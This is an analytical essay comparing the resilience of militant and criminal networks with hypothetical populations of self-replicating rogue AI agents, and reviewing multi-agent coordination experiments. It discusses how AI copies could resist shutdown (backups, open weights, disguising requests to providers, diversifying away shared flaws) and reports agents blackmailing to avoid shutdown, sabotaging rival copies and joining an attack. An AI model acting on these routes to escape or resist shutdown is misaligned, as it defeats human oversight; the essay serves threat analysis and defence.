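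Real networks can be more fragile than the simulated one. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled the average distance between nodes, and removing about 3 percent broke the network up. Neither threshold necessarily holds for an armed group. Zech and Gabbay (2016) ask whether militant networks are scale-free, and observe that empirical studies have mostly focused on other questions, such as who the key individuals are.

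### What a map of links leaves out

These calculations assume that nobody replaces a lost member and that the survivors form no new links. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, acknowledges that robustness almost always depends on how a system behaves over time, but it covers only the pattern of links.

A map of links therefore doesn't show who can be replaced. The hub of a star might be a courier who only forwards messages, and anyone with his list of contacts could quickly take over. A member of a ring might be the only one with access to the group's money, and his arrest would leave the other nine still in contact but unable to act. Price's two conditions for a worthwhile target are that the leader matters and that succession is difficult, and the map shows neither. It also omits common dependencies, such as a shared bank account or message board, unless somebody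 draws them as nodes.

A map of a network's hubs can also go out of date. In *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, Morselli and Petit (2007) studied a Montreal smuggling network during a two-year investigation in which police seized 11 shipments but arrested nobody until the final phase. Using transcripts of intercepted communications, they found that under this pressure, and before any arrests, the network decentralized and its critical members changed. A list of hubs from the first year could therefore have misled the police in the second.

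Morselli and Petit suggest that this flexibility, usually taken for resilience, may have worsened the network's eventual collapse. They studied only one case, and wiretaps reveal more about members who talk on the phone than about those who avoid it.

### Slow messages and duplicated work

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones (2008), in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks*, make the fullest case against the idea that networks have an advantage over states. They define a network as people who deal with one another repeatedly but have no authority entitled to settle their disputes. They chose prominent networks that had enjoyed some success, reasoning that these should best show networks' advantages. Choosing cases this way makes their examples of failure stronger evidence, but it can't show how often networks fail.

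Communication is slower without a hub partly because nobody knows who has the information. Instead of asking a central directory once, a member has to ask his neighbors, who ask theirs, until somebody knows the answer or they give up. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones cite Gnutella, a file-sharing network without a directory, whose searches were often far less efficient than those of networks like Napster, which sent every query to a central server.

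Each extra link also adds a chance of error. A message to the far side of the ten-member ring travels five links. If each link passes it on correctly 95 percent of the time, the message arrives intact 77 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent over two links in the star.

The Quebec Liberation Front (FLQ) shows what can happen when messages don't arrive. It was a loose set of cells of friends and relatives who wanted an independent Quebec. In October 1970 one cell kidnapped a British diplomat, and another, apparently unaware of the first cell's strategy, kidnapped Pierre Laporte, the province's labor minister. The first cell announced that the FLQ would release both men if the government met two of its demands. The second insisted on all of them. Laporte was later killed, and the movement lost its popular support as a result. The cells had not been feuding. In the account that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni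 and Jones follow, the breakdown resulted from the loose structure and the lack of central authority.

Even people who agree completely will waste effort if they can't divide the work. Suppose ten unlinked members face ten equally urgent tasks and each picks one at random. The expected number of tasks that anyone takes up is

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5,

so three or four go undone while several people duplicate one another's work. A hub could avoid this by handing out a list.

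However, Heger, Jung and Wong (2012) point out in *Organizing for Resistance* that removing one part of a group does much less damage when other parts do the same job. A hierarchy that gives each job to one specialist gets more done until it loses that specialist.

### Training and learning

Any number of cells can use the same written manual, but beginners who learn from it have no instructor to correct their mistakes. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue that successful militant organizations have often relied on central training camps for this reason, and that members who train themselves are less competent. Only one of the people behind the 2004 Madrid train bombings had attended a camp or had experience of a terrorist campaign. Three of their thirteen bombs failed to explode, and information from one of the three led to arrests within days. The other ten killed more than 190 people,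 so poor training did more to get the bombers caught than to limit the harm.

Networks also have trouble learning from experience. Michael Kenney found in his research on drug traffickers that a cell in a compartmentalized group tends to learn only from what happens to it directly. Nobody has the job of collecting what each cell has learned, checking it and passing it on.

A network without a hub can be unable to fix a problem that everyone in it recognizes. By the early 1880s the Berlin police had thoroughly infiltrated the German anarchists, and they kept arresting the couriers who smuggled in the movement's banned journal, *Freiheit*. Viktor Dave, an anarchist in London, proposed that a small commission of trusted people take over the smuggling. Rival leaders on the continent objected that a distribution center in London would make the movement more vulnerable. They had a point, since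 the commission would have been a hub. But nobody had the authority to choose between the two risks, so the old system and the arrests continued.

### Money, discipline and secrecy

The principal-agent problem that Abrahms and Potter used to explain attacks on civilians applies to money as well. An operative who receives cash for an attack can keep some of it. If he would gain *g* by cheating, and his leader would catch him with probability *p* and impose a penalty *L*, then self-interest keeps him honest only if

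*pL* ≥ *g*.

If a member could steal $2,000 and the penalty is as bad for him as losing $10,000, his leader must catch at least one theft in five to deter him.

A company raises *p* with receipts and audits. A covert group can do the same, but the records can be used as evidence against it and the inspectors can become witnesses. Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* uses agency theory, case studies and terrorists' own internal documents to examine how groups handle this. The dilemma is that the tools leaders use to monitor and discipline their operatives also create weaknesses that governments can exploit. If each report to a leader carried a 1 percent risk of exposing him, to use an invented figure, fifty reports a year would carry a risk of about 40 percent. He could ask for fewer reports, but then he would know less about what his people are doing.

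The Provisional IRA accepted some of that risk. In the late 1970s it created an internal security department to investigate failed operations and find traitors, and it dismissed some units that had run careless operations. Heger and colleagues think this accountability made its members more professional.

Groups without a center depend on reputation instead, which can work badly under pressure. When the police seized their shipments, the Montreal smugglers blamed one another. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones write that those responsible for failed shipments became increasingly reckless as they tried to make up the losses and regain the others' trust. They concede that threats from a boss might have had the same effect, but suspect that people with a secure place in an organization would have panicked less.

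Weak control can also turn members against each other. A study of warring gangs in St. Louis found that killings were more likely within gangs than between them, and attributed this mainly to the lack of central control and discipline. *Who Can Keep the Peace*, a study of insurgent groups, argues that leaders can start and stop violence only if they both hand out resources directly, with no rival supplier, and have followers united by strong ties and shared norms. If this is right, close links between peers don't substitute for a leader's control of resources.

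Decentralized groups can also be less secure, contrary to what Beam claimed. In the Italian underground of the 1970s, some left-wing organizations let local leaders recruit whole groups of supporters without background checks or approval from above. These organizations grew quickly, but the state infiltrated them on a large scale. The Red Brigades responded by tightening their hierarchy and control over recruitment. Isolated cells also can't warn one another about an informer who moves between them.

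These cases all involve a trade-off between secrecy and efficiency, and Kilberg starts from the same trade-off to explain how terrorist groups choose a structure. Contact between members speeds up their work but exposes them. How much contact a group needs depends on what it does. Smugglers have customers waiting and goods to move, so they can't stay silent for long. One former trafficker said that international smugglers had to make thousands of phone calls, and that elaborate codes led to "disastrous misunderstandings". People planning a single attack may be able to stay silent for months, though they lose the chance to correct mistakes during that time.

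### Large operations and lethality

Coordination matters most when an operation fails if any part is missing. If ten unlinked members must cover ten tasks and each picks one at random, the chance that they cover all ten is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,750. Real cells don't choose at random, but they do need some way to learn what the others are doing.

The militants who assassinated President Anwar al-Sadat of Egypt in October 1981 failed at the larger part of their plan, an uprising. They belonged to a coalition of autonomous groups that had agreed to coordinate only the year before, and their leaders disagreed about whether to strike at all. To prevent dissent and leaks, the organizers told many local leaders about the plan very late, some only hours in advance. The authorities crushed the uprising within days, and more than 300 members of the network went on trial.

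Heger and colleagues tested whether hierarchical groups carry out more harmful attacks, using data on about 20,800 attacks by 57 groups between 1970 and 2010. They expected a clear chain of command, accountability and specialization to make each attack more harmful. They measured harm as the total number of people killed or injured in each attack.

Hierarchy was hard to measure because no database recorded it. They counted a group as hierarchical if it was centralized, ideally with a single base, and provided services such as schooling or medical care, which they took as a sign of specialized departments. A stricter version of this test also required the group to be nationalist.

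On the first measure, hierarchical groups killed or injured an average of 8.11 people per attack, compared with 5.65 for the others. But their median was lower, at 1 compared with 2. The typical attack by a hierarchical group was therefore slightly less harmful, and a small number of very large attacks raised the average. This fits the idea that hierarchies are better at big operations more than the idea that all their attacks are deadlier.

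They then controlled for the type of attack and target, whether the group was religious or state-sponsored, and the country's regime and power, and they left out the five attacks with more than 1,000 casualties. The expected number of casualties was 1.93 times as high for hierarchical groups on the first measure (95 percent range roughly 0.9 to 4.2) and 2.87 times as high on the stricter one (roughly 1.8 to 4.5), with the ranges calculated from the standard errors. The first result is compatible with no difference, and it was no longer even marginally significant when they excluded al-Qaeda and its affiliates. The second is much firmer, but it may partly reflect something about nationalists.

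The measure also misclassifies at least one important group, the Shining Path, which carried out the largest attack in the data (the database records 10,000 injured). The measure counts the group as non-hierarchical, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones use it as their example of how hierarchy creates cohesion. In addition, a group that can run clinics probably has more people and money than one that can't. The models don't control for group size, so some of the apparent effect of hierarchy could come from resources.

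Heger and colleagues supplement the statistics with the history of ETA, whose structure changed greatly over several decades. They conclude that the more hierarchical ETA was, the more easily it could organize lethal attacks. Comparing a group with itself at different times removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between groups, although a group's resources and the strength of the police can change along with its structure.

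Casualties are a poor measure of success for groups that try to avoid them, such as the Earth Liberation Front. Heger and colleagues acknowledge that property and economic damage would count too, but the available data mostly cover deaths and injuries.

Al-Qaeda's history seems to support the same conclusion, though its decline can't show how much structure mattered. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue that its most successful operations, the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa and the attacks of 11 September 2001, took place while its top tier was hierarchical and supervised them closely. A council reviewed proposals, selected a few, and supplied money and training. After al-Qaeda lost Afghanistan, local groups carried out nearly all the attacks, mostly on softer targets. But at about the same time as it lost its structure, it also lost its territory, its camps and many of its members,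 and intelligence services around the world were hunting it, which would have weakened any organization.

Some of their other examples are even weaker. They use Aum Shinrikyo to show that networks split when they grow, and say that it expanded rapidly in the late 1990s. Most of its members had left by then, and the cult, led by Asahara, had hardly been a network even before that.

### The case for networks

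John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, two American defense analysts, made the best-known argument on the other side. They used "netwar" to mean conflict in which dispersed groups coordinate as networks instead of through a chain of command, and edited *Networks and Netwars* for RAND in 2001. Their central claim is that new communications technology gives such groups an advantage over hierarchies, including states. The slogan "it takes a network to fight a network" is associated with this view.

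The argument is that networks are faster than hierarchies as well as harder to destroy. In a hierarchy, information travels up to a decision-maker and orders travel back down, so a busy headquarters delays everyone. People in a network can act on what they see locally and tell whoever needs to know. They can add a partner without reorganizing anything, drop one who performs badly, try a new method without asking permission, and work around the loss of a contact. Kenney describes Colombian traffickers who responded to police crackdowns by moving their crops and laboratories and opening new routes.

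Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones agree that networks can have these advantages, but not all of them at once. Much of the theory came from research on companies, which can advertise for partners, sign contracts and sue. An illegal network needs people it can trust, and usually finds them among friends and relatives. In one sample of Red Brigades recruits, 70 percent already had at least one friend in the organization, and in Sageman's sample of Islamist militants, at least 75 percent had earlier ties of family or friendship. Such ties make betrayal less likely, but they also limit how fast the network can grow and make it awkward to drop an unhelpful partner.

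Cheap communication therefore helps most when it is also low-risk. Members of a legal protest movement can call one another all day. For a hunted group, a free phone call may still lead to an arrest, and in 2004 the authorities in London tapped more than 100 phone lines during one investigation of a bomb plot. Encrypted messaging has since made the content of conversations harder to intercept, so the older cases probably overstate this risk. Encryption doesn't show whether the person at the other end is an informer, however.

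The members also have to want roughly the same thing, because faster messages don't settle disagreements. In the 1990s the Islamic Salvation Front, a banned Algerian party, had leaders in exile who wanted to avoid endorsing violence and leaders in Algeria who refused to reject it. They could easily reach the public, but their statements conflicted, and outsiders couldn't tell who spoke for the movement. The work must suit a network too. People can search many places at once with little coordination, but an operation with a fixed sequence needs a person or an agreed procedure to set the order.

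Reading a message takes time, even if sending it takes no effort. Linking every pair of members in a group of *n* takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. If each of the thousand sends everyone else one message a day, each has 999 to read. AI agents could read far more than people can, but they would still have to agree on who does what. Human groups usually cope by letting a few members filter the messages, which makes those members hubs, or by moving to a shared board, which becomes a center.

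## Whether a population of AI copies has a leader to remove

Losing one member can cripple a human network when only that member has the money, knows the suppliers, or has everyone's trust. Copies of an AI model seem to avoid this problem, since they run on the same weights and can presumably do the same work. Air and colleagues conclude that once an agent leaves the machines it started on and begins to replicate, "there is no single off switch". The AI company Anthropic made a similar claim about self-spreading models in October 2026, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

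Spelled out, the argument that such a population is immune to decapitation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Removing a member harms a group only if that member did something the rest need and cannot soon replace.
2. Any copy can do what any other copy can.
3. No copy depends on a particular other copy.
4. Therefore, removing any one copy leaves the rest intact.

The conclusion covers only the removal of copies, one at a time. Every copy could depend on the same server without contradicting any of the premises, since a server isn't a copy. At best, the argument shows that the population has no leader, but it could still have a center of some other kind.

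*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a different reason for pessimism. Once a self-sustaining population has spread, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere it runs. This is a weakness of the defenders and would matter just as much if the population had an obvious leader. Governments could agree to grant that authority without changing the agents.

The first premise is a version of Price's two conditions for a worthwhile target, but it leaves out the value of evidence captured with the target. Peruvian police seized a computer along with Guzmán, and losing it would have hurt the Shining Path even if Guzmán had been of no use to the group. Capturing an AI copy can hurt the rest of the population in the same way, because investigators who seize the machine it runs on may find its instructions, its logs and the accounts it uses. Deleting the copy remotely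 could destroy that evidence, so capture may be worth more than removal even when no copy matters more than the others.

### Are copies interchangeable?

The second premise is about a copy's abilities, but replacing a copy also depends on what it has. Two copies with the same weights, tools and information have the same abilities, but one may also have a year of notes, the password to an account and a working relationship with somebody who rents it servers. If that copy disappears, a fresh one will be just as capable but won't have any of these.

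Most of what a replacement copy lacks can be stored in files, which are much easier to pass on than a leader's charisma. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from early 2026, describes agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools and memory. The text files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. Even with its history and to-do list, an agent's files would take about a second to upload. A population that kept backups could therefore replace a lost member almost at once.

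But backups make secrets easier to steal. Suppose a population keeps its money in one account, and defenders have a 1 percent chance of seizing any given copy in a month. If one copy has the password, there is a 1 percent chance that the others lose access to the money. If ten copies have it, defenders are very unlikely to seize them all, but the chance that they get the password from at least one is

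1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

and they might then be able to freeze the account. With a hundred copies, that chance is 63 percent. Price's terrorist leaders faced the same choice when they decided whether to write down how their groups worked.

The members of a spreading AI population may not be copies of one another. In a simplified test that Anthropic published in October 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run), set up working AI models on all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 was not replicating itself. With 744 billion parameters, it was too large for those machines, so it ran elsewhere and installed a model with only 8 billion. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence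 of steps without GLM-5.2 directing it.

A population like that would effectively have a leader. The small models could not do the work of the large one, GLM-5.2, so shutting down the machine that ran it would presumably have stopped the spread.

### Independent of one another, dependent on the same thing

The third premise is true if every copy has everything it needs, but false if the agents divide their work under an orchestrator, at least until another agent takes over the orchestrator's job. In intermediate cases, agents can be independent and still share a host, a payment channel or a place to store messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through one shared message board.

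Avoiding such dependencies takes work. A population spread over fifty hosts needs fifty accounts and a way to pay for them. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that an agent could start on a free hosting plan, which would suit a population with little money. But if only a few companies offer suitable plans, many copies will end up on the same hosts even if no one planned it.

### Open weights or a company's model

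An agent's most important dependency is its model. Some agents run an open-weight model on a machine they control, while others send each request over the internet to a company that runs the model. The table compares the two setups, using the essay's assumptions of 500 billion parameters, at most a megabyte of text files, and a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second.

| | Runs an open-weight model | Calls a company's model |
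|---|---|---|
| What a new copy needs | Weights, software and text files, about 1 terabyte | Text files, up to 1 megabyte, and free software |
| Time to upload it | About nine days | About a second |
| Who can cut off every copy at once | Nobody, unless the copies share a host or something else | The company |
| Who can retrain the model | Whoever controls the copy, if they have enough computing power | The company |

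A population of AI agents that all call one company's model has a center even if no agent leads it. The provider gives no orders, and the agents may know nothing about one another, but they all stop if it refuses their requests. The provider has a stronger hold over them than the Provisional IRA's leadership had over units whose weapons it controlled. A unit without guns could still think about how to get more, but an agent that has lost its model can't work out how to replace it unless its software already names an alternative.

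The provider can use this power only if it can tell the agents' requests from those of ordinary customers, and *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that agents could disguise them. The agents could also switch to another company's model. When the essay appeared, only the most sophisticated models could keep such an agent working for long, so a few companies could have cut off most of them. The essay predicted that more models would become good enough, including open ones. If a population can move between six providers, no single provider can cut it off, but the six together are still a center because they could do so jointly.

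Running an open-weight model removes that center but creates considerable practical difficulties. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thinks the size of capable models would make them easy to detect. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, quotes him asking how much noise it would make to send 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time an agent broke into another machine. Smaller models are easier to hide but less capable, and cheap machines run even these very slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a 500-token page would take more than twenty minutes.

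The owners of the machines can also shut copies down. A hosting company can switch off a server it rents out, and the owner of a hijacked television box can unplug it. But if the copies run on enough machines with different owners, any one owner doing this would have little effect on the population.

### Copies compared with fighters

Beam relied on a shared ideology to make people in separate cells react to events in the same way. Shared weights do this better, and they produce closer agreement than Earth First! got from people who read the same journal. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents building a game chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a branch of their code. In a writing workshop, agents with no guidance on subject matter repeatedly gave their first story the same title. Agents selling goods in a simulated market matched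 one another's prices to the penny even after the researchers removed their private channels.

Similar reactions can still produce chaos. When Anthropic gave agents a computer system with limited capacity but no way to coordinate with one another, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117. Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does it. They could talk to one another, but they still all betrayed one another at the same moment. Beam's cells would have had this problem too if they had reacted similarly, as he assumed they would.

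A population of copies with backups could also restore a lost agent in seconds, whereas Hezbollah took about a month to settle on a permanent successor to Nasrallah and never recovered his standing. Outsiders might take longer to accept the restored agent. Militant alliances often end when a leader dies, because his partners had trusted him personally. Anthropic observes that agents currently have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. A partner who never trusted the old copy has no reason to miss it, but without that trust the population will also struggle to make lasting agreements.

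Killing a leader can make him a martyr, as Jordan thinks happened with Hamas. Deleting a copy doesn't change the weights that the other copies run on, and they may not learn of the deletion, so a reaction is more likely to come from people than from the other copies. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that some people might help self-replicating agents for ideological reasons, and mentions one person who already wants to release them. Shutting down a well-known agent could win it sympathy from people like that, though this is speculation.

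The comparison is even less certain when it comes to fear. Threats of death or prison can make members of a human group leave, stop taking part or inform on the others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) refers to earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Those experiments show that the threat of shutdown can change a model's behavior for the worse in some scenarios, but not that deleting one copy would deter the others. A copy may have little reason to protect itself if the others share its goal and can complete the work without it.

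Some copies might refuse to cooperate with the rest. METR's *Brief independent investigation* shows that one agent in the Hugging Face incident refused to take part after concluding that another agent was doing something malicious. Human defectors are valuable because of what they know, and this agent could have been too if it had reported what it saw. Copies might also defect together. An argument that persuades one copy to stop is more likely to persuade the next than it would be if the next were a different person, provided the two copies have similar instructions and memories.

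The Red Brigades found most of their recruits among friends. A population of AI copies needs computers and money to grow, not personal ties or persuasion. But each new copy brings less than a human recruit, who may have savings, a spare room, a trade or a relative who works at a port. The hundredth copy adds only working time to what the first ninety-nine already had.

Copies also lack the personal ties that help human groups keep out informers. An agent can't be certain from messages alone that another agent runs the same weights or has the same aim. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent planned to disguise its own program as a rival's. An investigator running a copy of the same open-weight model could presumably pass as a member of the population.

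### Do copies keep the same goal?

Copies of a model have similar habits because they share weights, but much of what they try to do at any moment comes from their instructions. Anthropic tested what happens when those instructions conflict by running three copies of a model at a time and telling each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The copies had four hours and didn't know about each other at first.

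All the models Anthropic tested soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction, even though those agents were copies of the same model. The agents locked one another out of the system and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Some agents gave up. In other runs, agents recognized the conflict, removed the harmful code and asked a person to intervene.

The outcome depended on the model, with 120 runs for each. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Greater capability did not fully explain the difference, because Mythos-class models often locked out the others before making peace. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their original instructions.

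The experiment is good evidence that shared weights don't guarantee a shared goal. It also suggests that some models can settle their differences without a leader, which the remnants of the Shining Path could not do after 1999. But Anthropic created the conflict by giving the copies different tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly copies that start with the same goal would drift apart.

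AI copies could drift in several ways. An agent like those in *Personality Self-Replicators* changes whenever it adds something to its own files, and new copies inherit the change. A commenter on that piece adds that such an agent can easily switch to another model but probably can't do much to retrain the one it uses, because it relies on a company's best models. An agent with its own weights can in principle alter those too.

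Even a small chance that an agent's aim changes when it copies itself adds up over generations. If the chance were 2 percent per copy and nothing corrected the changes, then after fifty generations only about 36 percent of the copies (0.98⁵⁰) would come from a line in which the aim had never changed. Both assumptions are invented. A population could compare its members' files with a fixed original, but somebody would have to keep the original, and the copies would have to accept it as authoritative. The original would then be a center for information and perhaps close to a source of orders.

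Selection could change the purpose of a population of AI copies without any copy deciding to change it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which evade detection better or earn money more efficiently will outcompete the rest, until the population consists of systems suited to survival and spread. For example, if one in a thousand copies drops its original task and this group doubles each month, while the rest keep working on the task and increase by half each month, the first group would make up half the population after two years.

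Selection for faster-spreading copies requires lasting differences between copies, and enough time and resources for the faster ones to take over. Most changes to an agent's files might also make it worse at spreading, and a line of copies can die out. The argument is plausible in theory, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* has no observed population of rogue agents to test it on.

If the copies' aims diverge, it becomes harder to ask whether the population has a leader, because there may be several populations. Copies that started from one file could end up competing for the same machines.

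### The cost of being alike

Beam argued that cells with no links can't betray one another. But capturing one AI copy can expose identical copies it has never had contact with, because whatever defenders learn from one may apply to all. If the model is open-weight, defenders can download and study the weights without catching a copy, whereas police had no duplicate of Guzmán to study.

Anthropic calls agents "low variance", meaning that agents with similar models, software and circumstances tend to act alike, so if one makes a bad decision, many others probably will too. In one experiment, agents that were free to build anything impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

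A shared flaw is dangerous for the same reason as a shared host. Suppose there are 100 copies, each with a 5 percent chance of having some flaw that lets defenders disable it. The average loss is five copies, whether or not the copies are alike. If their flaws are independent, the chance of losing all 100 is practically zero. If the copies are identical, there is a 95 percent chance of losing none and a 5 percent chance of losing every one. Defenders can also keep looking. If they investigate twenty possible flaws, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being real, the chance that at least one works against the whole population is

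1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A shared habit can be as useful to investigators as a shared flaw. If rogue copies tended to choose the same unusual file name, as Anthropic's agents did when naming their code, investigators could search for it. The search would also find some innocent agents running the same model, so a match would be a lead but would prove little by itself.

Open weights make some flaws last longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that developers cannot patch weaknesses in open-weight models because they no longer host the weights. AISI is worried about people who misuse the models, but the same fact could help defenders against rogue copies. A weakness in the weights remains unless the copies retrain themselves, switch models or change the software around them. Flaws in that software may not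 last as long, because developers patch agent frameworks quickly, as *Personality Self-Replicators* notes.

A population could protect itself by becoming more varied. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all use the same model. But variety also weakens the argument for immunity, because copies with different models, memories and skills are harder to replace and more likely to disagree. The second premise is closest to the truth when the copies are identical, but a single discovery can then defeat them all.

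### How close such a population is

AISI tested models on simplified versions of 11 tasks involved in self-replication. The best models' success rate rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by summer 2025, but AISI judged them "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI did not yet have evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

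Air and colleagues went further in 2026 with a controlled test of the whole process. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that success rates rose within a year from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's. Those models can't reach their own weights, so they installed a different model, according to TokenFeed's *AI agents can now hack, spread and copy themselves fast*. The 81 percent is therefore how often Anthropic's models succeeded in installing another model, and only the open-weight models copied themselves. O'Reilly notes that the researchers had deliberately made the target machines vulnerable.

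In October, Gupta (2026) reported in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that small models in Anthropic's experiments could do the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Anthropic thought they might manage it by the end of the year if they kept improving at the same rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that he saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the company's account. A few days before Gupta's article, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

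*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes what a full escape might lead to. It is a variation on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of very rapid AI progress, and because it is a forecast, it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. In this scenario, the first rogue agents appear in mid-2026, after a developer releases a capable open model, and grow to about 100,000 by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027. If Sourbut is right, the first rogue agents have not appeared on schedule.

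The forecast's description of the population is more useful. In Ånestrand's scenario, 70 percent of the 100,000 agents earn money, 20 percent conduct cyberwarfare, 7 percent have miscellaneous goals and 3 percent want to cause destruction. Most of the agents that earn money send it to the people or companies that launched them, and the cyberwarfare agents start out with resources from states. Many of the agents therefore began with human sponsors, and some still follow their sponsors' instructions. Arresting a sponsor might cut off money or new instructions, but it would not stop an agent that could already support itself.

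## How well AI agents work together without a coordinator

A population of AI agents that can survive the loss of any one member may still be bad at working together. Human groups without a coordinator pass messages slowly, duplicate one another's work and leave known problems unfixed. AI agents might avoid some of these difficulties, since they can read thousands of messages and copies of one model tend to react alike. Researchers have tested this by giving the same tasks to teams of agents with and without a coordinator.

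### Giving up the orchestrator or giving up the links

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five designs:

- A *single agent* does the whole task.
- In the *independent* design, several agents work without any contact, and an aggregator joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In the *centralized* design, an orchestrator runs the team, and the other agents communicate only with it.
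- In the *decentralized* design, every agent can message every other, and they debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- The *hybrid* design has an orchestrator but also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

The independent team resembles Beam's unlinked cells, and the decentralized team is a network of linked peers. Comparing the two separates the disadvantage of having no leader from that of having no links.

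The researchers ran 260 combinations of design, task and model. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The members of a team shared a total computing budget equal to that of a single agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on five of the six benchmarks, averaged over the models.

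| Task | Single | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

Teams performed only slightly differently without an orchestrator. The decentralized teams beat the centralized ones on web research, office work and crafting, and came within about two points of them on the other two benchmarks. Removing the links between agents hurt performance much more, and the independent teams came last among the three team designs on all five. The exception was a sixth benchmark, made up of command-line tasks, where the independent teams completed 35 percent, the centralized teams 28 percent and a single agent 34 percent. The software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks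 per model and design, so small gaps in them may be noise.

The task mattered more than whether agents worked as peers or under an orchestrator. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another read the news, so every kind of team beat the single agent. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to make the item, although only the third job was necessary.

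Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45 percent of the tasks. Their results for office work don't fit this rule, because decentralized teams improved on a single agent that already completed 63 percent. The effect lost statistical significance when they accounted for all 260 results coming from just six benchmarks.

### How errors grow

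To measure whether a team makes more mistakes than one agent would, Kim and colleagues define a task-level error amplification factor,

*A* = *E*(team) / *E*(single),

where *E* is the share of tasks that end in failure. A factor above 1 means that working as a team added errors, and a factor below 1 means that it removed some.

In the Minecraft tasks, the single agent failed 43.2 percent of the time, the decentralized team 66.8 percent, and the independent team 83.0 percent. The decentralized team therefore failed about 1.5 times as often as the single agent, and the independent team about 1.9 times as often. In financial analysis, the decentralized team failed 39.1 percent of the time and the single agent 65.1 percent, so the team failed about 0.6 times as often.

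The article reports that teams of agents generally fail roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Its average success rates imply slightly more favorable ratios of 1.18 for independent teams, 1.01 for centralized teams and 0.98 for decentralized teams. Decentralized teams, whose agents communicate as peers, therefore failed about as often as one agent on average.

The same article reports a second measure, trace-level amplification, which gives far larger numbers and is easily confused with the first. It uses the text the agents generate while working to estimate how much extra work results from coordination failures. It is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. These can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agents failed 53 percent of the time on average, so a team could not fail even twice as often. The definition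 also fits the independent teams poorly, since their members don't coordinate and the article counts no coordination failures for them. In the article's statistical model, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

The more direct evidence about mistakes is less dramatic. One common error was losing track of a necessary fact that the agent had already established. The rate was 24.1 percent in independent teams, 11.2 percent in decentralized ones and 8.3 percent in centralized ones. An orchestrator limited this error most, but peers who read one another's work also caught much of it.

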